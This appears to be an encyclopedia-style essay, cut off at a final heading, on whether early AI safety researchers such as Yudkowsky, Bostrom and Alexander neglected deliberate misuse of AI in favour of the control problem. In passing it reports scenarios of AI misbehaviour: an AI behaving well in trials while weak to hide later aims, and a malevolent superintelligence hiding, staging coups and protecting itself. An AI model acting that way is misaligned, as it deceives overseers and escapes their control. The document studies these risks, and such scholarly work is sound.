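# Whether early AI safety work dismissed the risk of misuse

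## Misuse, misalignment and the early AI safety groups

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In its early period, from about 2000 to 2017, a few people at or near two small organisations did most of the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one of these, the Singularity Institute, in the United States, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the other, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford. Several of these people thought it was premature to worry about who would use a superintelligent machine, because nobody knew how to make one do what anybody wanted. Critics say they did not examine the deliberate misuse of AI, and defenders reply that the field never dismissed misuse as a whole.

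### The terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. When a fraudster has a program write ten thousand convincing letters to pensioners, the program may be working perfectly. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, which can happen even when everyone involved means well. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of an AI that learns from its programmers to make humans smile and ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

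Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, drew the line in much the same place. They described AI safety as the effort to make systems reliably achieve what their designers and users intend, without unintended harm, and took as their own subject the harm that somebody does intend. (Their vocabulary is a little looser. They also speak of "unintentional forms of AI misuse", such as algorithmic bias, whereas misuse in the sense of this dispute always involves intent.)

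Some dangers are neither misuse nor misalignment. For example, companies racing to build a powerful AI might each skimp on testing for fear of losing. The danger comes from the competition, even though no company means any harm. Brundage and colleagues set such cases aside as a separate problem, but FHI researchers did study them. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a winner-takes-all contest can push competitors to choose speed over caution. So the early groups also thought about how people behave around AI, though the people in that model are careless rather than malicious.

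A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The early writers' central question was the control problem, or how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend. The smiley-face example shows why this is a problem. The programmers wanted happy people, but they gave the machine a stand-in for happy people, and it pursued the stand-in. A more intelligent machine would only be better at producing smiley faces. Several writers concluded from this that misuse of a superintelligence matters only once someone can control one. The dispute is about this control-first argument.

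How much the argument covers depends partly on how fast AI improves. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from weak to superhuman within days, weeks or months, which leaves little time to react. At any speed, there must be some period when AI is strong enough to help a criminal or an army but not yet strong enough to escape everyone's control. If the whole transition takes a month, misusers have hardly any time to exploit that period, but if it takes thirty years, misuse could go on for a long time before the control problem arises in its full form.

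### Who did the work

The main dates run as follows.

- 2000: Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute, at first in order to speed up the development of AI. He later turns it towards the dangers.
- 2004: Yudkowsky publishes *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, on what aims a superintelligence should have.
- 2005: Bostrom founds FHI with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist.
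- 2008: FHI holds a conference on global catastrophic risks. AI is one topic among several, and Yudkowsky is one of the speakers.
- 2011 and 2012: FHI hires its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. In 2012 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opens at Cambridge.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute takes the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
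- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which becomes a bestseller.
- 2016: The Center for Human-Compatible AI launches and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the funder Open Philanthropy makes the subject a focus area in the same year.
- 2017: FHI holds a workshop at Oxford in February on malicious uses of AI. Allan Dafoe joins the institute and sets up its Governance of AI Program.
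- February 2018: Brundage and 25 co-authors, seven of the 26 with an FHI affiliation, publish the malicious-use report.

For roughly the first half of this period, AI was a side topic even in Oxford. In FHI's early years Bostrom had three salaried researchers besides himself, and one of them, Sandberg, recalls that they had to do less relevant work to pay the bills. Much of it was on the ethics of human enhancement, for which they had European Union money. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an outsider's account, also dates the turn to AI to the early 2010s, when the field was coming out of one of its slow periods. The turn was partly accidental, since Bostrom had begun a book in 2009 on existential risks, meaning those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the book.

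Funding was also small. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that FHI and MIRI did almost all of the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than fifty organisations had some explicit AI safety programme. Most of these were tiny. At the end of 2016, MIRI still had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. The industry figures are guesses based on conversations. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which counts events in the field's history by year, shows a similar pattern, with very few events until 2012 or 2013 and a steep rise from 2015 to 2017, though the author warns that the counts reflect how many events were collected,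 not how much work people did.

The funding estimates include only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. They leave out people who worked on near-term AI policy, as they would a police analyst who studied automated fraud in 2016. The figures therefore show how few people did early AI safety work, but not how many people elsewhere were thinking about misuse.

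Seven research fellows cannot study everything, so the lack of a paper on some subject is weak evidence that nobody had thought of it. But a group that small, whose members read one another's work and went to the same conferences, can also overlook the same problem for years without anyone pointing it out. In 2014 the field was split about evenly between FHI, which worked mainly on large strategic questions, and MIRI, whose technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind most of the AI progress of that decade. Researchers who were not looking closely at deep learning may have been less likely to notice how criminals could soon use it.

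### Two meanings of "dismissed"

Dismissing a risk can mean ranking it below another risk for stated reasons, or never examining it. If a patient has a severed artery and a broken wrist, one doctor might treat the artery first and be able to explain why the wrist can wait, while another might treat the artery and never notice the wrist. An observer couldn't tell them apart by their actions until the bleeding stopped, when only the first doctor would go on to treat the wrist.

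Much of the evidence about early AI safety shows what people worked on but not why. Sandberg writes that FHI's focus in AI was "mainly on risk purely from AI systems with no human maliciousness", and names the 2018 report as the exception. He says that, in general, FHI's members debated priorities from early on, accepted that many worthy topics were best left to others or to the future, and tried to work where they could contribute most. That approach could easily have put misuse low on the list, since armies, police forces and computer security firms already worried about malicious people. But Sandberg doesn't give it as FHI's reason for leaving misuse alone. He was also writing in 2024, and warned that his history would be neither unbiased nor complete.

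### Builders and users

Misuse needs dividing as well, because the early writers could have been right about one kind of it and blind to another.

In 2004, Yudkowsky was already addressing the possibility that someone would build a superintelligence for harmful ends, because people occasionally asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. If the builder cannot control the AI, it will pursue whatever aims it happens to have, and on the control-first argument the builder's malice makes no difference. If the builder can control it, the danger is a human takeover, in which a person or small group uses obedient AI systems to seize lasting power.

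A malicious user can use a weaker system, one that exists or soon will, for an ordinary crime or an act of war or repression, without having built it. The important measure is uplift, which is how much the system raises his success at the harmful task compared with the tools he already had. A program that tells a burglar how to break a window gives him almost no uplift. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that was already available, at least as a research demonstration, or plausible within five years, which limited them to this kind of misuse. Their cases include automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim), attacks with consumer drones, and governments that analyse mass-collected data to suppress dissent.

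The early literature does mention malicious users. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) lists cyber attacks, new tools for terrorists and assassins, and oppressive regimes that identify dissidents more efficiently. The list is part of a passage on near-term effects, where Bostrom judges that good effects in the same areas seem at least equally plausible and advises policy makers to keep monitoring them.

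The control-first argument is worded as a claim about superintelligence, so someone could accept all of it and still need to address misuse of weaker systems, such as phishing. It justifies setting that misuse aside only with a further premise, for instance that takeoff will be fast and the period of weaker systems therefore short, or that other people are dealing with those systems. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the early writers held such a premise and said so.

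### Four tests

A low ranking for misuse does not by itself show whether it was reasoned or an oversight. Four questions about its context help to tell which.

1. Did the writers give reasons? The reasons should date from the time of the ranking. A justification that someone supplies fifteen years later may be perfectly sincere and still be a reconstruction. It also has to be a reason about misuse in particular: "we work where we can add most" would justify leaving out almost anything.

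2. Did they state the conditions under which the reasons hold? Any ranking of risks rests on assumptions about the world, such as how fast AI will improve or who is likely to build it first. A writer who spells these out gives readers a way to notice when the ranking has expired. One who leaves them tacit may not notice it himself.

3. Did they examine the alternative? This asks for more than a mention. To examine misuse is to work through who would do what with which system, and how bad it could get, far enough that the answer could have come out against the ranking. Bostrom's 2017 passage is an awkward middle case, because he names the dangers and gives a reason for not weighting them heavily, but in that passage he does not follow any single attack from start to finish.

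4. Did they revise the ranking when the conditions changed? This is the test that separates the two doctors, and it is also the hardest to apply to a field. Institutions change their subjects when they hire new people. FHI's workshop on malicious use took place in the same year that it set up its governance programme under a newcomer, so the 2018 report could be a case of the early writers changing their minds, or of other people arriving with different interests.

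Whether early AI safety work dismissed misuse may depend on the writer and on whether the misuse is by AI's builders or its users. Yudkowsky's 2004 reply to a question about al-Qaeda is evidence of his views on malicious builders, but not much evidence of what anyone at Oxford thought about automated fraud ten years later.

Writers who put control first argue that it is premature to ask who would use a superintelligence, and for what, until someone can control one. Their critics argue that the early field neglected deliberate harm by people, including harm done with much weaker systems, because of this argument or simply out of habit. Defenders of the early writers reply that they gave lower priority only to the misuse of a superintelligence that nobody could yet control, and never dismissed misuse in general.

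## The case that controlling the AI had to come first

The best-known versions of the control-first argument come from Yudkowsky, who made it several times between 2001 and 2016, from Bostrom, and from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogged about AI risk. They tended to make it while answering someone else's question, so its steps are spread across several texts.

### An AI that takes nobody's orders

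In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected machines to pass the human level very quickly, because an AI could improve itself, add hardware and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons. He told designers to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force. He called the goal "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that helps people and does not harm them.

This early text does discuss dangerous builders, when it considers whether to ban AI. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that humanity give up certain technologies. Yudkowsky thought a ban would fail because growing computing power would bring AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He worried that such builders were less likely to have thought about Friendliness. The passage doesn't discuss whether they might also want to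 hurt anyone.

He had another reason to think little about users. A Friendly AI, he insisted, "isn't a tool". Once complete, it would be independent of its programmers and would treat their requests just as it would the same requests from a stranger. A thief can drive a stolen tank because it works for whoever sits at the controls, but an AI of this kind would have no controls to steal. On this reasoning, nobody could misuse the AI whether the engineers failed or succeeded. But success would rule out misuse only if the people who solve the technical problem also choose to build an AI that obeys no one, including themselves.

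### The question about al-Qaeda

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky split the work into three problems. Engineers must keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. They must choose something nice for it to do. They must also find a way to specify goals that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species, which he called "the hard part".

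The designer's wishes affect only the choice of goal, and that choice has no effect until the designer can make a machine pursue it. Until then, Yudkowsky wrote, "it doesn't matter what the would-be designer of a superintelligence wants". He compared people who argued about the goal to revolutionaries in cafés writing constitutions for a government they are nowhere near setting up.

This claim is about which problem had to be solved first. He also thought a project could solve every technical problem and still fail by choosing badly, as he said most successful revolutions do. In his view, such failures are rarer only because a project has to get everything else right before it can fail this way.

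When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI, he answered that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and added sarcastically that this was of course much more worrying than tiny smiley faces. His point was that without a solution to the control problem, the terrorists could give the machine only a crude stand-in for the world they want, such as the text of the Qur'an. Everyone would die, just as they would if well-meaning programmers trained an AI on smiles.

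Since the outcome would be the same whoever built the AI, the only remaining question was who would build it first. Yudkowsky thought university and company researchers were far more likely than terrorists to do so. He said he would worry about terrorists once he was through worrying about well-intentioned young academics with millions of dollars in venture capital.

He also thought that asking about terrorists gives people an excuse to go back to "screaming about politics", which feels like progress only because human psychology evolved in small tribes. This warning is a guess about where people's attention goes once they start thinking about villains. It would apply equally well if terrorists were a serious danger, so it is not evidence that they are harmless.

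Yudkowsky also considered al-Qaeda programmers who could control their AI, but only with extra assumptions. He thought anyone able to solve that problem would have to be unusually careful and rational, so he supposed that the programmers would also be afraid of getting the future of Islam wrong. In his story, one of them asks what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. He would ignore them if they told him to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice general enough that each side would want the other to take it, such as not to trust one's present opinions and to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more. The programmers then take this advice themselves, since they too might be mistaken.

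That story covers fanatics who fear being wrong, but not a person who can control the AI and simply wants the world for himself. Yudkowsky called such a person Dennis, someone who thinks it only fair that he should own the world outright. But when Yudkowsky asked whether rival projects would have anything to fight over, he first excluded all projects run by Dennises. Even about the rest, he wrote that he didn't know.

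### Removing the motive to fight

One stated aim of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was to avoid giving people now alive a reason to fight over how the AI starts out. The AI would estimate what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. The programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks", would count for no more than anyone else, so a faction that captured the project would gain nothing by it if it kept to the design.

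He also held that the programmers could switch the AI off but must not steer it once it was running, because he regarded steering it as taking over the world. So in 2004 he was already thinking about how a small group might seize power with an obedient AI, though the group he had in mind was his own. His safeguard was a rule that honest programmers would follow.

He considered politics so distracting that he charged people to argue about it. On SL4, a mailing list for discussing these ideas, people had to donate to the Singularity Institute before arguing about what kind of world the AI would create. The price was $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity (the arrival of superhuman AI). People could still discuss the technical side and point out problems with the plan for free.

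Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubted that a fair design would be enough. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky's list of his positions, Hanson wrote that many people would see an attempt to create an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them, however kind its aims. Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to be fair by handing the decision to all of humanity, and that by Hanson's reasoning one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

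Yudkowsky's list also states the default outcome more plainly than his earlier work. Researchers with "shallow insights" build an AI that can improve itself. It does so haphazardly, and its values drift until it is smart enough to improve itself without further drift. Whatever values it has by then become permanent. Nobody in this scenario is malicious. Yudkowsky wrote that "Good intentions are not only common, they're cheap," and that the story wasn't about good versus evil.

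### Bostrom's two agency problems

In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom drew on the principal-agent problem from economics, which arises when a principal relies on an agent to act for him but can't be sure that the agent will. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gave the example of hiring someone to find you a house. The person you hire can lie about how many houses he looked at, and he has little reason to look hard because he only wants his fee and won't have to live there.

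The people who pay for an AI project can't be sure that its engineers will serve their interests. Bostrom considered this a familiar problem with familiar remedies, such as background checks, good version control and several independent monitors. But he noted that these remedies take time and money, and that a project in a close race might skimp on them, with catastrophic results.

The project has a second agency problem, with the AI itself. Bostrom calls this the control problem, and he thought it would need new techniques. With most technologies, engineers can run small trials and infer how the full-scale version will behave. But an AI capable of strategic planning would have reason to behave well while it was weak, whatever it was going to do later, so its good behaviour in trials would prove little. The engineers would also have to solve the problem in the first system to become superintelligent,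 before it did.

This division differs from the one between misuse and misalignment, though the two may look alike. Bostrom's human problem is about engineers who betray their sponsor. If a dictator pays for the project, his engineers serve him loyally, and the AI does exactly what he wants, there is no agency problem in Bostrom's sense, but everyone else in the country still faces a serious problem.

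Bostrom deals with the dictator more briefly in the next chapter. He warns that even if an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions, worked exactly as intended, its operator might misuse it. The oracle could give the operator enough power to dominate the world, possibly without any legitimate claim to that power. Bostrom leaves a fuller discussion to a later chapter.

An online reading group went through the book section by section in late 2014. *Superintelligence 13*, its post on this chapter, explains why even successful control might not be enough. Methods that only restrain an AI, such as limiting its contact with the outside world, make it less useful, so a less careful project could soon overtake a careful one by using an unrestrained AI. In the comments, a political scientist objected to how often participants said "we", writing that politics always includes a "them"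 and that rogue states could hire technical talent too.

### Nice people and God-Emperors

Yudkowsky (2015) gave his shortest version of the argument in *The Value Loading Problem*, his answer to the Edge website's question about machines that think. He wrote that it "won't make much difference" whether nice or bad people get to advanced AI first, as long as neither group can build one with good values.

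He based this on David Hume's observation that no statement about how the world is settles how it ought to be. So however well an AI understands the world, its knowledge alone won't give it good goals. He also extended the smiley-face example. While the AI is weak, it can only make people smile, so the method appears to work, but it fails once the AI is smart enough to invent molecular machinery. The engineers may have only one chance to get this right, and the early evidence will be misleading.

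The claim is milder than the one he made in 2004, when he called the designer's intentions "irrelevant". It is also explicitly conditional. If a reader came to believe that nice people did know how to make nice AIs, this argument would give them no reason to keep ignoring bad people.

In *Moral hazards in AGI development*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed the risk that the people directing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities, might give in to temptation and, for instance, declare themselves "God-Emperors". He saw this as one reason to eventually want an AI that no human commands, guided by something like coherent extrapolated volition. But he thought nobody should build the first AGI that way, because of "far more difficult safety issues".

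The first AGI would therefore carry out particular tasks that people gave it. This made users' intentions matter again, because they could give it bad tasks. In the Arbital entry he proposed that the programmers and a separate body of overseers should both have to agree to a task before the AI did it. He warned that overseers face temptation too. He also wanted the arrangement to hold in practice, which it would not if, say, either side could rebuild the technology alone in a month.

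In the two-paragraph entry, Yudkowsky clearly describes the danger of a human takeover and proposes a safeguard. He ranks other safety problems above this danger because, he says, they are much harder. He doesn't work through who would be likely to attempt a takeover or how.

### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

OpenAI started in December 2015 with a promise to share its AI widely. The journalist Steven Levy asked its founders whether this would empower Dr. Evil, the villain of the *Austin Powers* films. Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, objected that Levy and the founders were talking about who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. If Dr. Evil did manage to use one, Alexander argued, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because anyone having that much control over the first superintelligence would be far better than they had any right to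 expect.

He suggested imagining a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral instead. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test his AI for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. He will win any fair race, because building an AI is quicker without checking how it will behave. Alexander had hoped that the smartest researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good's team. But if Dr. Good publishes his results, Dr. Amoral can download the AI and turn it on, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

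To illustrate this, Alexander made up an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In the 1920s, a group of rich and clever people fear that one country will get the bomb first and rule the world. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, but a mistake in building it sets off an explosion that destroys half the planet. They mail the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed without anyone having to intend it.

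Slate Star Codex also has a longer defence of fast takeoff, in which Alexander imagined a scale of animal intelligence based on how much evolutionary work each species took. Nematode worms are at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall in a tiny stretch at the top. If AI develops in a similar way, researchers might work for a long time to reach the level of a cow and then pass the human level almost at once. That would leave little time between the first useful AI and the point where nobody "has" the AIs.

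He compared the problem of controlling AI with fixing errors in Google Maps. Planning a route is fairly simple, excellent engineers have worked on it for years, and tens of millions of people test it every day, yet Google Maps still sometimes tells a driver to go over a cliff. Google then fixes the error, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them fix it.

Alexander described two cases in which his argument would not hold. If AI advances slowly, he expected many AIs of roughly equal ability, which people could adjust until they cooperated. Then, he wrote, "we have to worry about who controls those AIs", and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense. The second case was an AI that quickly becomes stronger than the US military and still obeys its user. In that case, he wrote, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil", and nobody should be giving him their research.

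In both conditions people can control the AI, whether it develops slowly or quickly, and Dr. Evil is a problem. Alexander's case for treating Dr. Evil as unimportant therefore depends mainly on people losing control of AI. Speed matters mainly because it leaves less time for testing, which makes control harder.

He also considered several ways people might abuse an AI that obeyed them. One company might dominate the market, as Microsoft once did with Windows. The rich might get better AIs than everyone else. Someone might become powerful enough to challenge the government, though he expected the government to notice and act first. Google might secretly take over the world, which he would dislike, though he wondered whether its co-founder Larry Page would be a worse ruler than the existing ones. He thought none of this was on the same scale as the likely destruction of the human race. He therefore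 examined some kinds of misuse before ranking them lower, but his examples are mostly about companies and concentrated power, and they do not include a criminal or terrorist with an AI of ordinary strength.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, these texts yield an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Fast takeoff.** AI will go from weak to far beyond human ability too quickly for people to react.
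2. **Hard control.** Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builder intends, and having good intentions does not help.
3. **One decisive system.** The first superintelligence will gain an advantage that no person, government or rival AI can counter.
4. **Careless builders first.** The people most likely to build it are researchers who mean no harm and have not solved the control problem.

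Therefore, people should work on controlling a superintelligence before they worry about who will use it and for what.

Each premise's contribution to the argument is a separate question from whether the premises are true and whether losing control of an AI makes its user's intentions irrelevant.

The argument depends mostly on control being hard. Some simple algebra shows why, though none of these writers uses it. Let p be the chance that the builder can control the AI. Let G be the value of the outcome if a good person controls it, B the value if a bad person does, and L the value if nobody does. A good builder gives an expected value of pG + (1 − p)L, and a bad builder gives pB + (1 − p)L. The difference is p(G − B), so who builds the AI matters more as control becomes more likely. If p is one in a hundred, replacing a bad builder with a good one is worth only a hundredth of what it would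 be worth if control were certain.

This assumes that both builders are equally likely to keep control, which Alexander does not. Dr. Good tests his AI, so he is more likely to keep control of it than Dr. Amoral is, and it matters enormously which of them finishes first. So the control-first writers do care who builds the AI. They want a careful builder, and they think kindness is no substitute for care. Yudkowsky believed that the two usually go together, writing in 2004 that most people careless enough to make foolish choices about an AI's morality would also botch the engineering.

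He further supported the view that AI would be hard to control with a numbered list of statements, and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) published the list with his replies. The first statement is the "orthogonality thesis", that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. The second is "instrumental convergence", illustrated by an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It need not hate people, but they are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but said the rest of the first statement had too much jargon for him to tell whether he agreed. Neither statement concerns the builder's motives, so if they are true, they apply equally to an AI built by a charity and one built by a terrorist cell.

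Fast takeoff matters to the argument because it would leave builders no time to correct their mistakes and misusers little time between the first dangerous AI and the first uncontrollable one. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky said that the argument would survive if the change took two years. But he was timing the change from the point at which an AI can keep improving itself. A takeoff that lasted a week could still come after forty years of weaker AI, which criminals could use the whole time. Yudkowsky did not claim that those years would be few, and in his 2015 answer on Edge he wrote that being concerned about superintelligence didn't mean he expected it soon.

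If one AI system gains a decisive advantage, the first failure to control it is final. Bostrom pointed out that laws and economic penalties can restrain an AI only while there is some balance of power, so they would not restrain such a system. If there were several superintelligences of similar strength, one project's loss of control might be survivable. Who controlled the others would then matter a good deal, because the response would come from those systems.

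The argument's last premise is that careless builders will create AI before malicious ones do. Someone who accepted only the other three premises would conclude that an AI from al-Qaeda and an AI from a university were equally deadly, but would not know which to guard against. Adding the last premise gives him a reason to focus on the university. For the Singularity Institute, that meant persuading AI researchers rather than finding terrorists, and, as Yudkowsky had planned since 2001, making progress on a Friendly AI of its own.

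The argument also rests on a judgement about how much is at stake. On Edge, Yudkowsky explained his focus on superintelligence by citing the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said that he robbed banks because that's where the money is. Yudkowsky thought most of the value of the future depended on superintelligence, which gave him a reason to pay less attention to weaker AI at any speed of takeoff. Alexander's tears of joy involve a different judgement about stakes, that B is far better than L because a world ruled by Dr. Evil still has people in it.

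### Later restatements

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, gave the two sides of the dispute easier names in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), which discusses AI that could automate science and technology. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing such AI too fast or too recklessly. In the "competition" frame, the important thing is which government or company develops it first. The two frames often lead to opposite advice. Someone in the competition frame may want to speed up a country or company they trust, while someone in the caution frame wants everyone to slow down.

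Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition, and some of his reasons resemble Yudkowsky's warning about politics. He thought people get more excited about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about avoiding an impersonal disaster, and are too sure who the good guys are. He also thought that working to get one's own side ahead can be lucrative and fun, and that a rival country is easier to fear than misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction. In a later post on his blog, Cold Takes, he added that the competition frame is easier to understand.

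But Karnofsky put "serious weight on both frames" and said he was quite uncertain which mattered more, because he treated it as an open question whether AI would be hard to control. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some of those who replied put the chance of AI drastically damaging the future, by failing to do what its makers intended, below 5 per cent, while others put it above 95 per cent. If specialists disagree that much, the value of p in the algebra is unknown, and so is the importance of who wins the race.

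His ranking of the outcomes on Cold Takes matches Alexander's. Misaligned AI is worst, followed by a scramble between countries that could leave one person or regime permanently in control of much of the galaxy. But he added in a footnote that the order isn't fixed, because the result could be worse than misaligned AI if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

Yudkowsky stated the case much more firmly. When he called alignment difficult in *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022, he meant that with existing techniques people were not on course to build a powerful AI that could be relied on not to kill literally everyone, a much lower bar than giving an AI perfect goals. If alignment is that difficult, neither a malicious builder nor a kind one would get what they wanted, since hardly anyone who wants to harm others also wants to die with them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague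 at MIRI, made the same point in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

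## The case that misuse was overlooked

The control-first writers did consider malicious builders, usually because somebody had asked about them, and then set them aside. The strongest charge against these writers is that they reasoned from a scenario in which a single AI, built by well-meaning people, overpowers a helpless humanity. That scenario has no role for a misuser, so on this view they left misuse out from the start and never weighed it against misalignment.

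No single critic makes the charge this fully. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Federico Pistono, an independent researcher, argued parts of it in 2015 and 2016, and Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute argued another part in 2025. Bryan Caplan also saw humans as the source of the danger, but he drew a very different lesson.

### Malice by design

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) observed that most AI safety work dealt with poor design, but he thought malevolent design was the field's most important problem. He identified eight pathways to dangerous AI, based on whether a system became dangerous before or after release and whether the cause was a deliberate human act, a human mistake, the system's environment, or the system changing by itself.

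He gave two main reasons. Malice can be at least as bad as any mistake, because a malicious designer can build in every flaw that a careless one might produce by accident. And sceptics can't dismiss a system that somebody built to be dangerous by saying, as they can of a predicted accident, that it may never happen.

Some of his examples don't require superintelligence. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor could sabotage a system before its release. Criminals could use software with "even limited intelligence" to run illegal markets, trade on inside information or cheat on their taxes, while the software shielded them from legal responsibility. He also described a hacker who changes one plus sign to a minus in a system meant to cure cancer, so that it tries to cause as many cases as possible.

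These examples show that malice can do great damage, but ranking risks also requires some idea of how likely they are. Yampolskiy offered no estimate of the likelihood of malice to weigh against the control-first premise that careless builders would come first. He did report another reply, that a benevolent superintelligence might arrive early and stop anyone from building a malevolent one. He thought this could work but probably wouldn't, because the malevolent one might come first and even a superintelligence would have practical limits.

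*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used Yampolskiy's eight pathways as the starting point for its classification of causes. One of its examples of deliberate harm after release is a person using a language model to write fake news for political gain.

### Counting the papers

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) compared AI safety with computer security, where researchers publish ways to break into systems as well as ways to protect them, and each kind of work improves the other. Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote that hundreds of AI safety papers had proposed ways to make a safe machine, but "nothing, to our knowledge" had appeared on how to design a malevolent one.

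They listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try, and said the list was far from complete. Militaries want cyber-weapons and robot soldiers, governments want to control people or bring down other governments, corporations want illegal monopolies, and "villains" want to take over the world. Hackers want to steal information or wreck infrastructure, and criminals want a machine to take the risk and the blame. Doomsday cults want the world to end, some depressed people might want to commit suicide by AI, and psychopaths might want a place in the history books. The remaining two are odder. People who deny that AI is dangerous might drop all caution in order to prove it, and unethical AI safety researchers might build a dangerous AI to protect their own funding. (The deniers intend no harm, so they have more in common with Alexander's Dr. Amoral than with Dr. Evil.)

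The count of papers is less reliable than it sounds. To support their figure of hundreds of papers, Pistono and Yampolskiy cited a survey of the field, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). When MIRI released an earlier version, it said the survey covered more than 250 references. But the published version's references include work on asteroid impacts, computer worms and the stock market crash of 2010, so the number of proposals for safe machines is smaller than the total number of references.

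The survey is an even worse guide to how much anyone had written about malice, because Sotala and Yampolskiy restricted it to the risk that an AGI might do harm "even if the intentions of their owners were benign" and left out most discussions of military machine ethics.

They did mention malicious owners. They wrote that AGI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whoever controls it, and that people could use it to develop weapons or plan political takeovers. They cited three earlier works on this, including one by Gubrud, whom they credited with introducing the term "AGI".

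Pistono and Yampolskiy also widened their claim by the end of their paper. They concluded that the scientific literature had not addressed malice in design at all, which can't be right, since Yampolskiy's own taxonomy had addressed it the previous November. Their narrower claim, that nobody had published a guide to designing a malevolent AI, may well be true. But people who worry about malevolent AI have an obvious reason not to publish one, and Pistono and Yampolskiy themselves withheld any details that would help a malefactor and that others could not quickly fix.

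The survey is better evidence for the charge than the count drawn from it. Sotala, a MIRI researcher, and Yampolskiy set out to map the whole field's responses to catastrophic risk from AGI. They gave malicious owners one paragraph, so they had clearly noticed misuse, and this wasn't an oversight in the plainest sense. But they then turned to benign owners without explaining the choice there, so the survey fails the test of giving a reason.

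### The villain disappears

Pistono and Yampolskiy's own account of malevolent AI also has problems. It begins with what malicious people would do and how others might stop them. A group that wanted to build such a system could do the opposite of what published safety advice recommends, for example by putting an untested AI on the internet or in charge of power stations. It could try to prevent an international oversight board by spreading doubt about the danger, as campaigners have done with climate change, or bribe the officials of a very small country to stay out of a treaty. It could also keep its code secret.

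The people on the list of eleven mostly drop out of the account once the AI arrives. The AI hires itself out to companies, builds a network of corporations that could dominate the market within a decade, stages several coups at once and lobbies legislators. It hides and avoids open force, which would attract attention. It protects itself and pursues its goals, and nobody seems to be giving it orders. Apart from its maker's bad intentions, it is much like the AI that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared, and humans are about as helpless against it.

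In their conclusion, Pistono and Yampolskiy return to the humans and make the harm depend on "whose bidding the system is doing". But they imagine a superintelligence that people can buy off the shelf and give whatever goals they like, which could exist only if somebody had solved the control problem. If nobody has, a dictator who orders a malevolent AI would fare no better than Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers.

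This reply doesn't work for two entries on the list. A doomsday cult, or a suicidal person who doesn't mind killing everyone else, might be content with an AI that nobody controls. The control-first writers can answer only that careless academics are likely to build one first.

### Safety that withstands an enemy

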